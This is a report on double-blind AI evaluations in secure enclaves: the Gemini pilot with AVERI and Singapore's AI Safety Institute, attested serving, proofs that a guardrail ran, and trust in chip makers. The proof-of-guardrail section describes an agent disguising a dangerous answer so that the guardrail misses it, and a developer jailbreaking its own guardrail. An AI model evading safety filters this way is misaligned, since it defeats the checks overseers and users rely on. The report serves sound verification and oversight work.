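The second pilot used model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The evaluation was "double-blind" in that Google couldn't see the test prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

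According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the first evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Trask and colleagues write that the prompts covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and that no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

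Both evaluations took place on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100. Google sent the weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. PySyft collected each side's code and ran it only after both had approved it.

### Running code that the other side can't read

The main difficulty was that Google and the evaluators also wanted to keep some of their code secret. An evaluator who can't read the developer's code can't be sure it won't copy the test prompts and send them out of the enclave.

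Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and hide the sensitive parts. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out. This assures the evaluator that the prompts can't leak, without revealing how the model works.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this, and the paper admits three gaps:

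- Gemini's software used some of Google's own unpublished components. Replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Outsiders couldn't reproduce every build. Google publishes reference measurements and source code for the enclave's operating system, and somebody outside validates the build process, but compiling it requires Google's private signing keys.
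- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last gap matters because an enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here Google was the cloud provider, the verifier and the developer of the model being tested. AVERI had good protection against accidental leaks of its prompts but weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat.

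Part of this would now be easy to fix. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that an Intel service can verify attestations for the type of Google enclave used in the pilot. Evaluators would still have to trust Intel, but they already do if they trust its processor.

The pilot shows that two organisations can run a private test on a proprietary model. But none of the technical paper, Google DeepMind's announcement and OpenMined's account gives a score, so readers can't compare the result with Google's own tests. AVERI also decrypted Gemini's answers and its staff graded them outside the enclave, so even a published score would have depended on unattested grading.

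Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which fits the 2024 timings. Companies may make this easier by selling ready-made arrangements. Tinfoil (2026), which offers enclave hosting, describes working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a set-up in which the auditor supplies the test, the laboratory supplies the model weights, and only the agreed results are released. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the idea, but standard software that many evaluators had already reviewed would save each new pair of organisations from starting again.

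### The test enclave and the public endpoint

An attested test run doesn't establish that the public gets the same model. Suppose an enclave attests in March that a model whose weights have a certain hash refused 490 of 500 requests. In May the developer runs its public service on ordinary servers. The March attestation remains valid whatever weights those servers use, because it describes a different machine. The paper on the Gemini pilot doesn't report that anyone published a hash of the weights or compared them with the ones behind Google's public service.

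An attested test can still help outsiders look for a mismatch. Statistical tests of the public endpoint compare its outputs with a reference sample, and an enclave could generate that sample and attest to the weights that produced it.

Stronger evidence requires *attested serving*, in which the developer also uses enclaves to run the model for customers. For Model X, a customer's app would ask for an attestation before sending the customer's request. It would compare the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter with those in the audit, then encrypt the request so that only that enclave could read it. If any hash had changed, the app could warn the customer that the 98% result might no longer apply.

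The app would have to check hashes automatically, since few people would do it themselves. Google has published open-source software that does part of this by confirming that a server is running approved software in an enclave before encrypting the prompt. Developers would also need to publish separate hashes for the parts that matter, or customers would get so many warnings that they would ignore them.

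Large companies already serve models from enclaves, as WhatsApp does, mainly to protect users' privacy. Lugani and Narjala report that Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing private AI requests, to Google's cloud, using Intel enclaves and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. They give no usage figures. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that comes closer to what Model X's customers need, because it publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its software and the system prompt.

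These services show that attested serving is feasible outside a laboratory. A user may learn that nobody else can read a prompt, but still not know whether the model that answers it has ever been evaluated. Schnabl and colleagues propose connecting attestations to a published safety result. None of the accounts describes a service that does this, even though much of the necessary machinery is the same.

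### Proving that a filter ran

Attestation can also cover a safety filter alone. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system for developers who claim that their AI agents use a particular filter, or *guardrail*. The developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside an enclave. Each response comes with an attestation that the guardrail's code ran, which any user can check offline. The agent stays private.

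The researchers built this system for OpenClaw, a type of AI agent, and report that it added a modest delay and detected simulated tampering. It would also reveal a changed filter, which proofs about the weights alone would miss.

A guardrail can run and still fail to stop a harmful answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* warns that a malicious developer could jailbreak the guardrail, and that proof that the guardrail ran shouldn't be advertised as proof of safety. For instance, the agent might disguise a dangerous answer so that the guardrail doesn't recognise it. Users can't inspect the agent, so they would see only a valid attestation. The method is most useful for an honest developer who wants to show that it hasn't switched off a well-tested guardrail.

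The guardrail's code also has to be public. That may suit small developers who use a standard filter. A large company might worry that publishing its filter would help people bypass it. It would then have to find an auditor willing to examine the code privately and vouch for its hash.

### Trust in the chip maker

An attestation is reliable only if the key that signed it is secure. If an attacker extracted a chip's secrets, or if the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to certify chips, someone could sign a false report that looked genuine. Mathematical proofs don't have this weakness, though they need correct software and sound cryptography.

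Researchers have repeatedly found ways to weaken enclaves. Some use side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or the pattern of encrypted memory. Other attacks interfere with the processor or give it false information about where data is stored. Duddu and He's security guarantee does not cover side-channel attacks. Manufacturers can often fix a known flaw, and since the attestation identifies the firmware version, an auditor can refuse machines that lack the fix.

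The damage depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who reads an enclave's memory might steal Model X's weights or the auditor's questions, but the 98% score would still be genuine. Someone who can alter the computation or steal the signing key could fake the score. A developer testing its own model would have a motive to do this, and it has unlimited physical access to machines in its own data centre. An auditor who doubts the developer could reduce this risk by insisting on a machine outside the developer's premises.

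Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three types of enclave, independently of the others. If readers accept a score only when all three agree, the attacker has about a 0.01% chance of forging it. But all three enclaves hold the weights and questions, so the attacker has about a 14% chance of stealing them from at least one.

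A developer of a very valuable model might reasonably reject that trade-off. It could run an ordinary refusal test of a less sensitive model on hardware from several manufacturers, and use a single well-guarded machine for a model whose theft would be dangerous.

Governments may find it harder to trust the manufacturers when dealing with each other. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon, which made the hardware in these projects, are all American. A rival government might suspect that American authorities could obtain a signing key, so it would probably want other evidence as well, such as the inspections proposed for AAL-4 audits.

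### Models that span many machines

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. At 8-bit precision each weight takes up one byte, so the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the developer would need at least five for the weights alone and more for the text being processed. At 16-bit precision the developer would need at least ten, which usually means more than one server. A two-trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 H100s even at 8-bit precision.

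All of these chips must be part of the attested system. The GPUs exchange intermediate results many times for each token, and an operator who could read or change those messages might learn about the weights or alter the answers. The developer therefore has to encrypt the connections. The auditor has to check an attestation for each machine and confirm that all of them are working on the same run, because one unprotected machine could undermine the rest.

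The 2024 pilot's report warned that larger clusters create new opportunities for leaks, because the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model even when the messages are encrypted. It listed this as a problem for future research, along with how to schedule large jobs across many enclaves.

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that H100 enclaves didn't support using several GPUs together. By June 2026, H100s were generally available in Google's enclaves for organisations that don't trust each other, and Google was previewing enclaves with newer Blackwell GPUs. Lugani and Narjala don't specify how many GPUs one enclave can combine, or whether an enclave can span several servers.

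The evaluations have remained small. The Gemini pilot used one H100, and Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many machines as the next milestone. Until then, a developer whose model doesn't fit on the available hardware may have to test a quantized copy.
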